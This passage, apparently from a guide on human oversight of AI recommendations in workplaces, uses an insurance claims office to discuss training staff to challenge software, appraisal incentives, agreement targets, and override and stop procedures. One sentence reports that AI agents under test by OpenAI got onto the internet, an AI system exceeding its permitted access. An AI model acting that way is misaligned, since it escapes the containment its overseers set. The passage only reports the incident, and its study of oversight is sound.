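"It's seen thousands of leaks," he says. "Approve it, and they can appeal if they don't like it."

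"I'm uncomfortable approving it. The software's summary doesn't mention the plumber's report. If the report is right, we owe them the full amount."

"We have 40 more of these to get through before noon."

"This is a safety issue. They're in their eighties, and they have no heating until someone pays for the repair. I won't approve the refusal as it stands. Will you take it out of the batch, or shall I ask the head of claims?"

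Her first two statements are the two challenges. Each adds a fact from the file, which matters because her supervisor's best argument is that the software is right 19 times in 20. To counter that, she needs more than a feeling, and she has a plumber's report that the software didn't take into account. With the script, she also doesn't have to invent a polite way to contradict her boss with 20 minutes to go, and her last sentence gives him an easy way to agree.

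Few insurance claims are about safety, and if officers use the word "safety" for an €80 mistake on a bicycle claim, supervisors will stop reacting to it. An office could agree on a different third phrase, such as "I can't put my name to this". Supervisors also have to learn the script, or they will hear three complaints when the officer meant two warnings and then a request to stop. Their reaction also depends on the consequences of disagreement for them and their staff, which a script can't determine.

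The evidence that such training changes behaviour is thin. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) tested trainee anaesthetists in simulated cases before and after they were taught the rule. They challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively the second time, but the study had no untrained group, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from having already done one simulation. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) was a randomised experiment with practising anaesthetists. Those who had attended a workshop on speaking up did not speak up significantly more in a simulated operation than those who hadn't attended.

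Both of these trials observed behaviour, which makes them more useful than a survey of whether people feel more confident about speaking up after a course. A survey is much easier to run, but many people will say yes because they have just learned what to say, and their answers predict little about what they will do in front of an impatient surgeon. The surgeon in these trials was an actor or a colleague playing a part, though, and neither trial involved a recommendation from a computer.

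### A session plan

The claims office could train both skills in two hours, with officers and supervisors in the same room.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Each officer decides 20 old claims alone, using the routine. The software was right on 15 and wrong on five. |
| 30 minutes | Everyone learns the right answers and sees two scores: wrong recommendations accepted, and right ones rejected. The group discusses the files that misled most people. |
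| 30 minutes | In pairs, one person contests a recommendation from the exercise and the other plays a supervisor who wants it approved. Then they swap. |

The wrong recommendations should be real ones from the office's past, because invented errors are likely to be either too obvious or unlike anything the software does. They should include at least one bad refusal, one wrong amount and one fraud that the software didn't flag, since practice on one kind of failure may not help with another. The office's list of past errors is biased because it contains only errors that somebody caught, so errors found in the random sample of files are especially valuable.

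A realistic session would have one error in 20 files, which is too few to learn from. But when Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI that drew diagrams with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, those who saw more errors used it less. The trainer should therefore tell officers that the session contains five times as many errors as their normal work. It is unclear whether that is enough to keep them from becoming too suspicious.

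The score for wrong recommendations has to stay separate from the score for right ones. Suppose an officer in training rejects four of five wrong recommendations and three of 15 right ones. She has made 16 good decisions out of 20, one more than a colleague who accepted everything. At her desk, where 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same rates would mean she caught 40 errors but rejected 190 right recommendations. If the trainer discussed only the error she missed, she would reject even more.

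Mistaken overrides are common enough to worry about. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. This is partly because most of the advice was correct. But changing how the system presented its advice altered how often participants followed it without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

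People can't easily give themselves this feedback. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI and its limitations, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups rated its influence higher than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed, but they didn't seem able to tell reliably whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues suggest that teachers review such cases with students afterwards.

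In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told the right answers adjusted their reliance to the assistant's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers note that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, which is a good reason to provide it in training. But feedback doesn't always work. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases where it leaves people's stated beliefs about the AI unchanged, cases where it changes them too little, and cases where it changes the beliefs but not how much people rely on the AI. A trainer who only asks officers what they now think of the software will miss the last of these. A second, shorter set of files at the end of the session would show whether their decisions had changed.

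The office should repeat the session, but no study described here shows how often. In the experiments with a comparison group, the test came at most two days after training. A half-hour refresher each month with five new files is a reasonable guess, and the office can adjust it if scores hold steady or fall sharply between sessions.

The organisation should also hold a full training session whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the software, because the old lessons may no longer apply. When Stringham and colleagues compared two models on the same school maths problems, five types of problem passed their cut-off for GPT-3.5-turbo and only one did for GPT-4o. If a new version of the claims software handles floods well, officers who remember the old training will keep rejecting its flood recommendations, and most of those rejections will be mistakes.

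## Why disagreeing with the system can cost an employee, and how appraisal can change that

An officer may find a bad refusal and know how to say so. But if her manager will hold the override against her at her next appraisal, she still has a good reason to approve the refusal, and training doesn't remove that reason.

### Lower bonuses for better decisions

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, researchers at Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and the business school ESMT Berlin, tested how managers treat people who depart from AI advice. In their laboratory experiment, described in a press release on ResponseSource, people received an AI recommendation and either followed it or used their own judgement. Managers then set each person's bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, and others saw only one or none.

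Managers paid lower bonuses to people who didn't follow the AI's advice, even when ignoring it led to a better outcome. According to the release, decision-makers then followed the AI against their own judgement for fear of the penalty, and decisions got worse. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post apparently about the same experiment, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly.

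The release gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty, so the managers may have cut bonuses by 2% or by 50%. It also says the results show over-reliance on AI "in many organisations", a claim that Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) repeats. A laboratory experiment can show that people playing managers behave this way, but not how many real managers do.

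The managers may also have had a defensible reason. Someone who ignores good advice and gets a good result may just have been lucky, and a manager who sees the decision but not the reasons for it can't tell luck from skill. If most overrides are mistakes, it's reasonable to suspect luck. The release recommends encouraging employees to override the AI whenever they disagree with it, which would help only if their disagreements are usually sound. Letting managers see the employees' reasons would be safer.

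### Who gets the blame

Following advice can also be a way to share the blame. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with 143 managers from German-speaking countries who each had a budget and at least one subordinate. The managers played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. Each received the same forecast from an adviser, either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers had deliberately made this forecast a bad one.

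A manager whose forecast missed by more than 10% would have to write a justification to the board, which would also question their competence. But the researchers gave some managers a way out. If they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, they wouldn't have to justify it, however wrong it turned out to be. The table shows how far managers moved the forecast on average:

| Adviser | No way out | No justification needed if they left the forecast unchanged |
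|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

With a human adviser, managers used the chance to shift blame and adjusted the bad forecast about half as much, but with an AI they didn't. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers can't be sure their superiors will accept blaming an algorithm as an excuse. Managers who felt at ease interacting with the AI did adjust its forecast less than those who didn't (4.48% against 6.85%), perhaps because they found it easier to blame.

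The evidence is modest. The difference between the human and the AI adviser just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and one of the four groups had only 23 people. The penalty was also mild, since participants earned less than €2 and the required justification was only 200 characters long. Some participants may have wanted to avoid typing, though that should have applied equally to both advisers.

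If the result holds in offices, following the software's recommendation protects an officer from blame less than people often assume. She could be blamed for accepting a wrong recommendation as well as for overriding a right one. Her decision would then depend on which of the two she expects to hurt her more.

Outsiders may not punish an employee for disagreeing with the system. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two survey experiments about judges and algorithmic advice, run on three representative American samples, which found no support for its hypothesis about blame. But survey respondents have no stake in the case, unlike an officer's manager.

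An officer may also comply without expecting any penalty. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, ran four studies modelled on social conformity research. They propose that people drop their own judgement partly because their workplace treats the algorithm as legitimate. If everyone in the claims office calls the software's figure "the amount" and an officer's own figure "a deviation", the officer may feel that she is breaking a rule even if there isn't one.

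### How sure an officer has to be

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models how people decide when an error has worse consequences for them if they went against a recommendation. A small invented example shows the effect.

At the claims office, a right override earns an officer 1 point of goodwill with her manager. A wrong override costs her 5, because the manager will ask why she thought she knew better. Accepting a wrong recommendation costs her 1, since everyone makes that mistake. Accepting a right one has no effect. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, she can expect:

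override: (1 × *p*) − 5 × (1 − *p*)

accept: −1 × *p*

The first is larger than the second only when *p* is above 5/7, so she should override only if she is more than about 71% sure that the software is wrong.

The firm has different payoffs. Catching an error saves it 10, and a wrong override costs it 4. The firm gains from an override when 10 × *p* is more than 4 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/7 (29%). When an officer's confidence is between 29% and 71%, an override would benefit the firm but hurt her, so she has a reason to stay quiet even if she is neither timid nor lazy.

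The software is wrong only 5% of the time, so an officer who knows nothing unusual about a file should still accept the recommendation. To reach the 29%, she needs some evidence, such as a plumber's report that contradicts the software's summary.

To see what the gap costs, imagine that officers have doubts about 80 files in a day and judge their own certainty accurately:

| How sure they are that the software is wrong | Files | Actually wrong | Value to the firm of overriding them all |
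|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 180 − 8 = 172 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 100 − 40 = 60 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 120 − 112 = 8 |

Officers who act in their own interest override only the first 20 files and leave 22 errors uncorrected, so the firm gets 172 of a possible 240. Nearly all the loss comes from the files on which they were 50% sure, because the firm gains almost nothing from the 30% files whether or not officers override them. An employer who wants more useful challenges should therefore focus most on cases where the officer is about 50% sure.

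The firm's threshold also depends on whether officers make the right decision after rejecting a wrong recommendation. The Estonian pupils who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers usually didn't find the right ones. If officers corrected only half the errors they rejected, overriding a wrong recommendation would save the firm 5 on average instead of 10, and the threshold would rise to 44%. But the calculation leaves out the harm that a wrong refusal does to a policyholder, such as a family without heating, and counting it would lower the threshold.

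For the officer, the threshold follows from three payoffs:

threshold = cost of a wrong override ÷ (cost of a wrong override + reward for a right override + cost of accepting an error)

Changing them one at a time shows which kinds of office silence people:

| Office | Wrong override costs | Right override earns | Accepting an error costs | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
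| Nobody notices accepted errors | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| Nobody notices right overrides either | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Both kinds of error cost the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Both cost the same, no credit for right overrides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The case in the third row is probably not rare. A manager hears about an override when it is wrong and somebody complains. Nobody complains about a correct payment, and a system error that an officer accepts may never be discovered. In such an office, speaking up is not worthwhile, however much an officer doubts the recommendation. Kremer's managers penalised right overrides too. If the officer in the original example also lost 1 point for a right override, she would again need to be completely certain.

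### Workplaces that punish agreement

Some employees have the opposite worry, that their employer will think less of them for relying on AI. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers expected HR managers to give lower scores to people who relied more on AI, so they relied on it less. Workers then ranked 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing the person's accuracy and use of AI in an earlier job, and were paid for predicting who would do well in the next job. They ranked mostly by accuracy, but a profile with accuracy 10 percentage points lower could still rank higher if that worker had relied less on AI. Having been through the same kind of evaluation themselves did not make these workers more lenient.

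Some of this may be sensible inference, since a worker who got 80% right mostly unaided has probably shown more skill than one who got 80% right by following the AI. But pay isn't the only reason people disregard AI advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found that people did so because of how others might see them, and performed worse as a result, even when nobody's opinion affected their pay.

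Together, these results and Kremer's experiment show that managers can penalise either choice. A manager assessing someone's ability may dislike signs of dependence, while a manager assessing a single decision may dislike the risk of overriding the system. If an office gave 5 points for a right override and took away only 1 for a wrong one or for an accepted error, an officer would override as soon as she was 14% sure the recommendation was wrong. Because that is well below the firm's 29%, she would override many good recommendations. An employer therefore shouldn't try to fix the problem by praising people for disagreeing.

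It also helps to distinguish disagreeing with the software from refusing to use it. If one officer never opens the recommendations and another reads every one and overrides 12% of them, only the first is refusing to use the software, while the second is doing her job. But if the office measures "AI adoption" by the share of recommendations each officer accepts, the second officer looks resistant, and the first may look better if her decisions happen to match the software's. The office can avoid this by recording separately whether an officer opened a recommendation and whether she followed it. A manager can reasonably require officers to open the recommendations without setting any expectation about how often they follow them.

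### Agreement targets

An *agreement target* is a goal or limit for how often, or how far, an employee may depart from the system's output. It expresses a manager's vague disapproval of such departures as a number.

The best-known dispute about such a target concerns naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It managed care after hospital stays for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of America's public health insurance for older people. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need nursing home care. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the software's estimate, down from 3% earlier.

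In the same year, families of deceased patients filed a class action against UnitedHealth over nH Predict (Killoran and Park, 2026, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*). The families allege that the insurer used the software to cut off care patients were entitled to, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the software's estimates. UnitedHealth replied that the software doesn't make coverage decisions. It said that the estimates help staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

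In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients and its duty of good faith. He did not decide whether the allegations are true, and Killoran and Park still presented them as allegations in April 2026. The case therefore doesn't prove that the target harmed patients or that UnitedHealth punished anyone for missing it.

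An agreement target can force employees to accept recommendations they know are wrong. If the claims office required officers to agree with 98% of the software's 1,000 daily recommendations, they could override only 20 a day, but the software makes 50 errors. Even officers who never made a mistake would have to let 30 errors through.

Even a target of 95% agreement, which matches the software's overall accuracy, is most restrictive where the software is least accurate. Suppose two of the 20 officers handle all 100 flood claims. Each sees 50 files, of which the software gets 15 wrong, but the target allows her to correct only two. Their colleagues see about one error each, which is within the limit. If the flood officers correct the errors they find, they look like the most disobedient staff, although they know the most about floods.

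A limit on how far an officer can depart from the recommendation has a similar effect. Staying within 1% of a recommended €400 means paying between €396 and €404, which leaves her no meaningful choice. If the limit applies to her average instead of to each file, she can pay one policyholder €500 more only by paying others €500 less in total, even though they have nothing to do with the mistake she is correcting.

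Managers have understandable reasons for wanting such a number. It's cheap to collect, and an officer who overrides half her files may well need attention. But an officer who accepts everything unread scores 100%, so the number can't distinguish the best reviewer from the worst. The office should drop it as an individual target and use it only as a reason to look at someone's files. (It has other uses for judging the software or the team as a whole.)

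Paying people for accurate decisions, a seemingly natural replacement, can make them rely more on an algorithm. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) tested different pay schemes on almost 1,500 people who estimated prices with an algorithm's help. People who were paid for their own performance or competed for a prize spent longer on the task and relied more on the algorithm than people paid a fixed wage.

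So people who had more to gain from being right followed the advice more. That is good if the algorithm estimates prices better than they do, and it suggests that performance pay would help most where people rely too little on advice. It gives no reason to expect people to challenge recommendations more often. A claims office would also struggle to copy the scheme, because it would need to know which decisions were right, and for most files it never finds out.

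### Judging the reasoning, not the result

The claims office often doesn't find out whether a decision was right. It may refuse a valid claim and never receive an appeal, or pay a fraudulent one and never detect the fraud. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) describes how people may keep overriding a more accurate machine because their work setting stops them from learning that it is more accurate, rather than because they distrust machines. A manager who appraises employees by known results lacks the same information, and will tend to reward whichever mistakes are hardest to discover.

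Even when the outcome of a decision is known, it can be a poor measure of how well an employee made that decision. For example, the software recommends refusing a €3,000 claim for stolen jewellery. One officer compares the police report with the receipts, finds that they agree, and pays. Another officer approves a recommended refusal of a similar claim without opening the file. Months later, both claims turn out to be fraudulent, the first supported by skilfully forged receipts. A manager who appraises the officers by results will rate the second more highly and discourage the first from checking the evidence.

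The alternative is to appraise the reasoning that an officer recorded when she made the decision. The record can be short:

> Paid €3,000 against a recommended refusal. Police report and receipts list the same four items. About 70% sure.

The system should lock the entry once she submits it, so that nobody can change it after the result is known. Each month, with the results hidden, the manager reads a few entries for each officer and checks whether the documents support what she wrote. He should read as many acceptances as overrides. At ten files per officer and six minutes per file, this takes 20 hours a month for 20 officers, so the office has to schedule time for it.

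Certainty estimates are useful over time. If an officer writes "70% sure" on 50 overrides that the office can check, and is right on about 35, her judgement deserves trust even though she was wrong on about 15. If she is right on only ten, she needs help judging her own certainty, and her manager can give it without accusing her of anything.

The office should ask for this record on the files that a trigger selects, whether the officer follows the recommendation or overrides it. Asking only about overrides risks discouraging them. Aschauer and colleagues cite work by Fildes and Goodwin in which forecasters who had to explain their adjustments in writing made fewer and smaller ones.

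*Managers Punish Employees*, which describes the ESMT study, makes similar recommendations, including better tools for evaluating the reasons for a deviation and rewards based on the quality of a decision, not just its outcome. These are proposals, and none of the experiments described here compared staff whose managers judged their reasoning with staff whose managers judged their results.

Appraising employees by their written reasons also has drawbacks. It favours people who write well, and it may push an experienced officer who senses that something is off about a garage's invoice, but can't say what, to invent a tidier reason than the one she had. The office could accept "This garage's invoices don't usually look like this" as a reason for sending the file to someone else, but ask for something firmer before she refuses the claim herself.

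The manager also has to treat errors of acceptance and errors of override alike. If an officer overpays by €500, it should count the same whether she typed the figure or approved the software's. The table of payoffs suggests that penalizing both errors equally, with some credit for correct overrides, could lower her threshold from 71% to 33%, close to the firm's 29%. Without the credit, it would fall only to 50%. Equal treatment also requires the office to look for accepted errors, most obviously in the random sample of files.

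### Reporting a mistake without punishment

The aviation industry has long tried to get people to report mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden. It uses the term *just culture* for rules under which an organisation doesn't punish honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing. If an airline punished every mistake, employees would have reason to hide any that didn't end in a crash.

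The United States has a well-developed version of this. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation another way. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation in the previous five years.

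The claims office could adopt a rule on the same lines:

> If you report your own mistake within ten working days, you will not be penalised for it, whether you accepted a wrong recommendation or overrode a right one. This protection does not cover fraud or a report you know to be false.

The report should go to someone who doesn't set the officer's bonus, and that person should remove her name before discussing it with anyone else. An officer who realises after work that she approved a refusal without reading the surveyor's letter then has a reason to report it the next morning, while the office can still pay the policyholder. Her report also shows the office an error that nobody caught, a kind missing from its training exercises.

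Removing names works less well in an office of 20 people than among all of a country's pilots. If only two officers handle flood claims, everyone will guess who filed a report about one. Immunity also can't stop a manager from privately thinking less of someone who reports. Aviation became safer for many reasons at once, so its record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from immunity, let alone what immunity would do for people who review AI recommendations.

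Immunity for reports made afterwards would not have helped Ms. Beebe with the sepsis alert. She needed to know, before she acted, that the hospital wouldn't discipline her for a reasonable override that turned out to be wrong. An office therefore needs a second promise, that it won't penalise anyone for an override with an honest reason on record. Both promises should be in writing, because a kind manager may leave. (Employment law may add some protection, but it's a poor substitute for a manager who keeps the promise.)

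### When protection shelters bad judgement

One objection to protecting overrides is that many of them are bad. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. If claims officers are like these judges, most of the overrides that a rule protects will be mistakes.

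People can also override recommendations for their own benefit. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers whose choice to follow an algorithm signals their ability. Workers who know less than the algorithm should follow it, but doing so may make them look as if they have nothing to add. Some may override it to look like experts. Others may want the software to fail because they fear for their jobs, and they could use a promise of immunity to slow work down.

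This objection rules out unconditional protection, but it doesn't justify punishing overrides in general, because people sometimes know things the system doesn't. One in ten of the judges did at least as well as the algorithm when they overrode it. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on which parts to stock. They did so somewhat more often for brand-new products, where the model had little past data, and for parts with volatile demand. Their discretion improved stocking decisions for the volatile parts because they anticipated changes in demand better than the model did. A blanket penalty would have discouraged these overrides along with the bad ones.

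A *good-faith test* can identify the overrides that deserve protection. An override passes if the officer honestly believed the recommendation was wrong and recorded a reason from the case before she knew the result. The reason doesn't have to be correct. "The garage lists roof damage, and the software allowed only for the bonnet" passes, even if the garage later admits that it lied. "I don't trust this system" fails, because it applies equally to all 1,000 files. A reason that the cited document plainly contradicts also fails, unless she can explain how she misread it.

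The test works on one override at a time, and an officer could pass it every time and still have poor judgement. The office therefore also needs to review people who repeatedly override without good grounds. A count of their wrong overrides is easy to misread, because even officers with excellent judgement can be wrong half the time. In the earlier example with 80 doubtful files, officers who did exactly what was best for the firm overrode all 80 and were wrong on 40 of them.

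A much lower success rate is a better reason to look closer, provided there are enough cases. An officer whose overrides are right half the time has less than a 1% chance of getting four or fewer right out of 20, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such a record. With only five overrides, the same officer has about a 20% chance of getting one or none right, so it would be unfair to conclude anything.

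The reviewer should then look for patterns across the files. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. If an officer with this habit thinks a claim is worth €900 and the software proposes €400, she pays €650. On the next file, where she has no special information, she splits the difference again. Each override may look reasonable on its own, but a reviewer who sees ten of them together will notice that the amounts always fall halfway between her estimate and the software's.

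An officer like this needs guidance rather than discipline. Someone should show her the ten files and explain that she should move further from the software's figure when she has found something in the file, and stay with it when she hasn't. Another officer may still be correcting an error that the supplier fixed in the last update, and a short training session will deal with that. If someone keeps overriding without reasons after such help, the office can require a second officer to approve her overrides for a few months. Discipline makes sense for officers who invent reasons or refuse to give any, and for those who keep accepting recommendations without opening the files.

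## How a challenge is raised, decided and answered

A claims officer opens a €3,400 claim for a kitchen fire. The software recommends refusing it on the grounds that the policy lapsed on 31 May, before the fire on 9 June. But the file contains a bank receipt showing that the policyholder paid for another year on 28 May. The officer is sure the refusal is wrong, and the office has promised not to penalise honest overrides. She can easily correct this claim, but the software may have missed other people's payments too, and she needs a way to raise that.

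### Three things an officer can do

She can override the recommendation, escalate the claim to a second reviewer, or stop the software from making recommendations on all claims of this kind. The rules might look like this:

| | Override one case | Escalate to a second reviewer | Stop all similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Any officer, up to her payment limit | Any officer | Any officer |
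| What she records | Her decision, the decisive fact and the document that shows it | Her question, what she has checked, and what would settle it | The suspected fault, an example, and the claims it could affect |
| Deadline | The normal one for the claim | Two working days | A response within 15 minutes, a decision by the end of the next working day |
| What happens meanwhile | Her decision takes effect at once | The office neither pays nor refuses | Officers decide these claims without the software |
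| Who decides | The officer | The second reviewer | The head of claims |

The deadlines are guesses, and no study described here has tested the scheme as a whole.

With the receipt in front of her, the officer can override the refusal and pay without anyone's approval.

Her reason has to go into a log that others can search. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study from Romania, describes hospital staff who stopped whenever two things didn't match, such as a patient and a wristband. In one case, laboratory staff withdrew samples because the label differed from the register. They prevented an error, but such episodes never entered the incident system, so nobody could count them or look for a common cause.

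Escalation is for doubts that an officer can't settle alone. Suppose a colleague gets a similar refusal that afternoon. The policyholder says she renewed by phone, but the file has no receipt. He writes: "Did she pay before 31 May? The bank's payment list would show it." A reviewer with access to the list can answer in five minutes. If the colleague had written "Please check this one", the reviewer would have had to read the file from the first page.

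Asking for a specific question also discourages people from escalating everything. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, had managers look for errors in documents. In the control group, 98% asked for an additional review when it was free, compared with 45% when they were penalized for unnecessary requests. Neither rate looks ideal. These managers found only about 42% of the errors on average, so many of those who didn't ask probably should have. Writing one sentence takes a little effort, which may be about the right amount of deterrent.

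The office also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. If the software's recommendation takes effect, the reviewer can defeat any challenge by ignoring it. Letting the officer's decision take effect gives the reviewer a reason to reply. Claims above the officer's payment limit should go to the head of claims instead, so that the officer can't pay out €50,000 just because the reviewer is on holiday. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has a similar rule for AI systems that write code. Each escalation has to identify what it pauses, and a human reviewer makes the final decision. According to the paper, nobody has measured whether this ordering works better than another.

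On Wednesday, the officer searches the log and finds that six of her colleagues have overridden similar refusals in the past week, which gives her good grounds for a stop. Suppose the software recommends 12 refusals a day for lapsed policies, and four of them are wrong. Each of the 20 officers would see about one error a week, too few to notice a pattern from her own files.

The stop should cover as few claims as possible. Officers get one in ten claims wrong without the software, so if they decide these 12 by hand, they will make about one error a day instead of up to four. Deciding all 1,000 by hand would cause far more errors than it prevented.

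A stop also needs a condition for restarting. In August 2026, after AI agents it was testing had got onto the internet, the AI company OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one type. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it first wanted to validate its safeguards and collect "more evidence of alignment". This was the company's decision rather than an employee's stop, and "more evidence" is a condition that is easy to declare met. The claims office can set a more exact condition by requiring the software, before the stop ends, to recommend payment on every old claim where the policyholder had renewed and still recommend refusal where the policy really had lapsed.

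### Why the decider shouldn't own the adoption target

The head of claims decides whether the stop continues. The manager responsible for getting staff to use the software shouldn't make this decision. Suppose she has promised the board that officers will use it on 99% of claims this quarter. Even this small stop removes 12 of 1,000 claims a day, which lowers the share to 98.8%, so she would know that continuing it means missing her target. She could weigh the evidence badly without being dishonest, because eight of the 12 refusals are right and she could sincerely see the other four as exceptions.

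But someone with no stake in the software might stop it too readily, since he loses nothing when officers spend hours on work the software does well. Whoever decides should therefore be accountable for both wrong decisions and delays, as the head of claims is. The manager with the target should still give evidence, because she probably knows the software best.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an automated recommendation not hurt anyone's career under a throughput metric, meaning a target for how many cases people process. It would be odd to protect the officer from such a target but let it influence the person who rules on her challenge.

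### The cord above the production line

Toyota's factories have the best-known form of stop authority. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, any member of staff who sees a threat to a vehicle's quality may stop the production line with a cord, which sets off a signal called "andon" in Japanese.

Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's own description of what happens when a worker pulls the cord. A numbered lamp lights and a supervisor hurries to that workstation, while the line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position at the end of the current job. If the worker and supervisor solve the problem before then, the line never stops.

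The claims office has a fixed position too, because the day's letters go out at noon. If an officer raises a suspected fault at 11:20, there are 40 minutes to look at it before the office has to hold back any letters, but somebody must be free to do so. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that a Toyota team leader's job is to be available when the process needs support, not to spend every second making parts. The office could put one experienced officer on call each day and give her 25 files instead of the usual 50. With all 50, she would not be free to meet the 15-minute deadline.

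Having a cord doesn't mean people will pull it. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites 2007 BBC figures showing that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at one Toyota plant and about twice a week at a Ford plant. Any differences in plant size or in what counted as a pull would have to be enormous to explain a thousandfold gap.

Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, explains a worker's decision to pull the cord by what happens to her afterwards. Pulling it lights a lamp with her station's number and brings a supervisor over, whereas if she leaves it alone, she goes home at the same time and somebody else finds the defect later. He argues that the supervisor's behaviour in the first ten seconds decides whether she will pull it again, especially when she was wrong. Graban is drawing on his consulting experience rather than measurements, but his account fits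 the incentives in the claims office, where an officer who expects a reprimand for a false alarm has to be very sure before she speaks.

The analogy fails on the most important point, which is whether people can notice the errors they have the authority to stop. A worker on the line can often see that a part is missing or a door doesn't fit, but an officer can't tell a wrong refusal for a lapsed policy from a right one until somebody opens the bank receipt, and so has no reason to use that authority. AHRQ notes that clinicians who review AI output often have little insight into how the system reached its conclusion.

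The office can partly make up for this by having the system search the log. For example, the system could alert the officer on call if three officers override refusals for the same reason within a week. This search won't help with faults that nobody has overridden. The random sample of files is better for finding those.

A software fault is also harder to contain than a badly fitted car door. Toyota can usually keep a defective car in the factory, but by the time the officer noticed the missed renewal, the software had been making the same mistake for weeks and many of the letters had already reached people's homes.

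### The answer

At Toyota, according to Lean Blog, once the supervisor arrives, the team contains the immediate problem, investigates its cause and improves the process. When no lamp is lit, the team leader is supposed to work on the causes of earlier calls. A claims office needs an equivalent, with three duties.

First, the officer who raised the challenge learns the outcome. A note such as "You were right, and we've paid" takes ten seconds to write. If she was wrong, she also needs to know why, or she is likely to make the same override again.

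Second, someone searches for similar cases, because otherwise the challenge would help only the family with the burnt kitchen. Suppose the office finds that the bank changed the format of its payment list six weeks ago, and the software has missed some renewals ever since. Over those 30 working days, the software recommended 12 refusals a day for lapsed policies, or 360 in total, and 120 of them were wrong. Officers overrode 45 of the wrong ones. The other 75 went out to policyholders, and the office now has to find these people, apologise and pay.

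Third, the system's owner, a named person, has ten working days to fix the fault or explain in writing why not. A reply that the fault is being looked into counts as an answer only if it gives a date. Declining to fix the fault can be reasonable. If a repair costs €40,000 and the bank will return to the old format next month, it may be better to keep deciding those 12 claims a day by hand.

*A 3-year review of MRI safety incidents* describes part of such a system at a British company that provides diagnostic scans. Its quality team reviewed all incident reports weekly. The company sent all MRI staff an urgent alert if a report was serious, and covered other trends in a monthly newsletter. It issued five alerts in the period. The review doesn't test whether the feedback made staff report more. A newsletter also can't replace an individual reply, because a radiographer can't learn from it what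 came of her own report.

People would learn to stop reporting errors if their reports went unanswered. Suppose an officer thinks there is an even chance that anyone reads her reports, and that if someone does, she has an 80% chance of hearing back within a month. After one report goes unanswered for a month, she should put the chance that anyone is reading at 17%, and after two, at 4%. It would then be sensible for her to stop writing them, even if the supplier had fixed both faults without telling her. She met each error only about once a week, so she would hardly notice that it had gone.

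Her managers would see fewer reports and might conclude that the software had improved. Smith School of Business' *Beware the AI Trojan Horse at Work* recommends tracking challenges to AI output as signals of quality. This is sensible but untested, and an office that tracks only the number of challenges can't tell whether the software is good or staff have given up on challenging it. It should also track how many challenges were answered and how long that took.

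### What leaders do when someone disagrees

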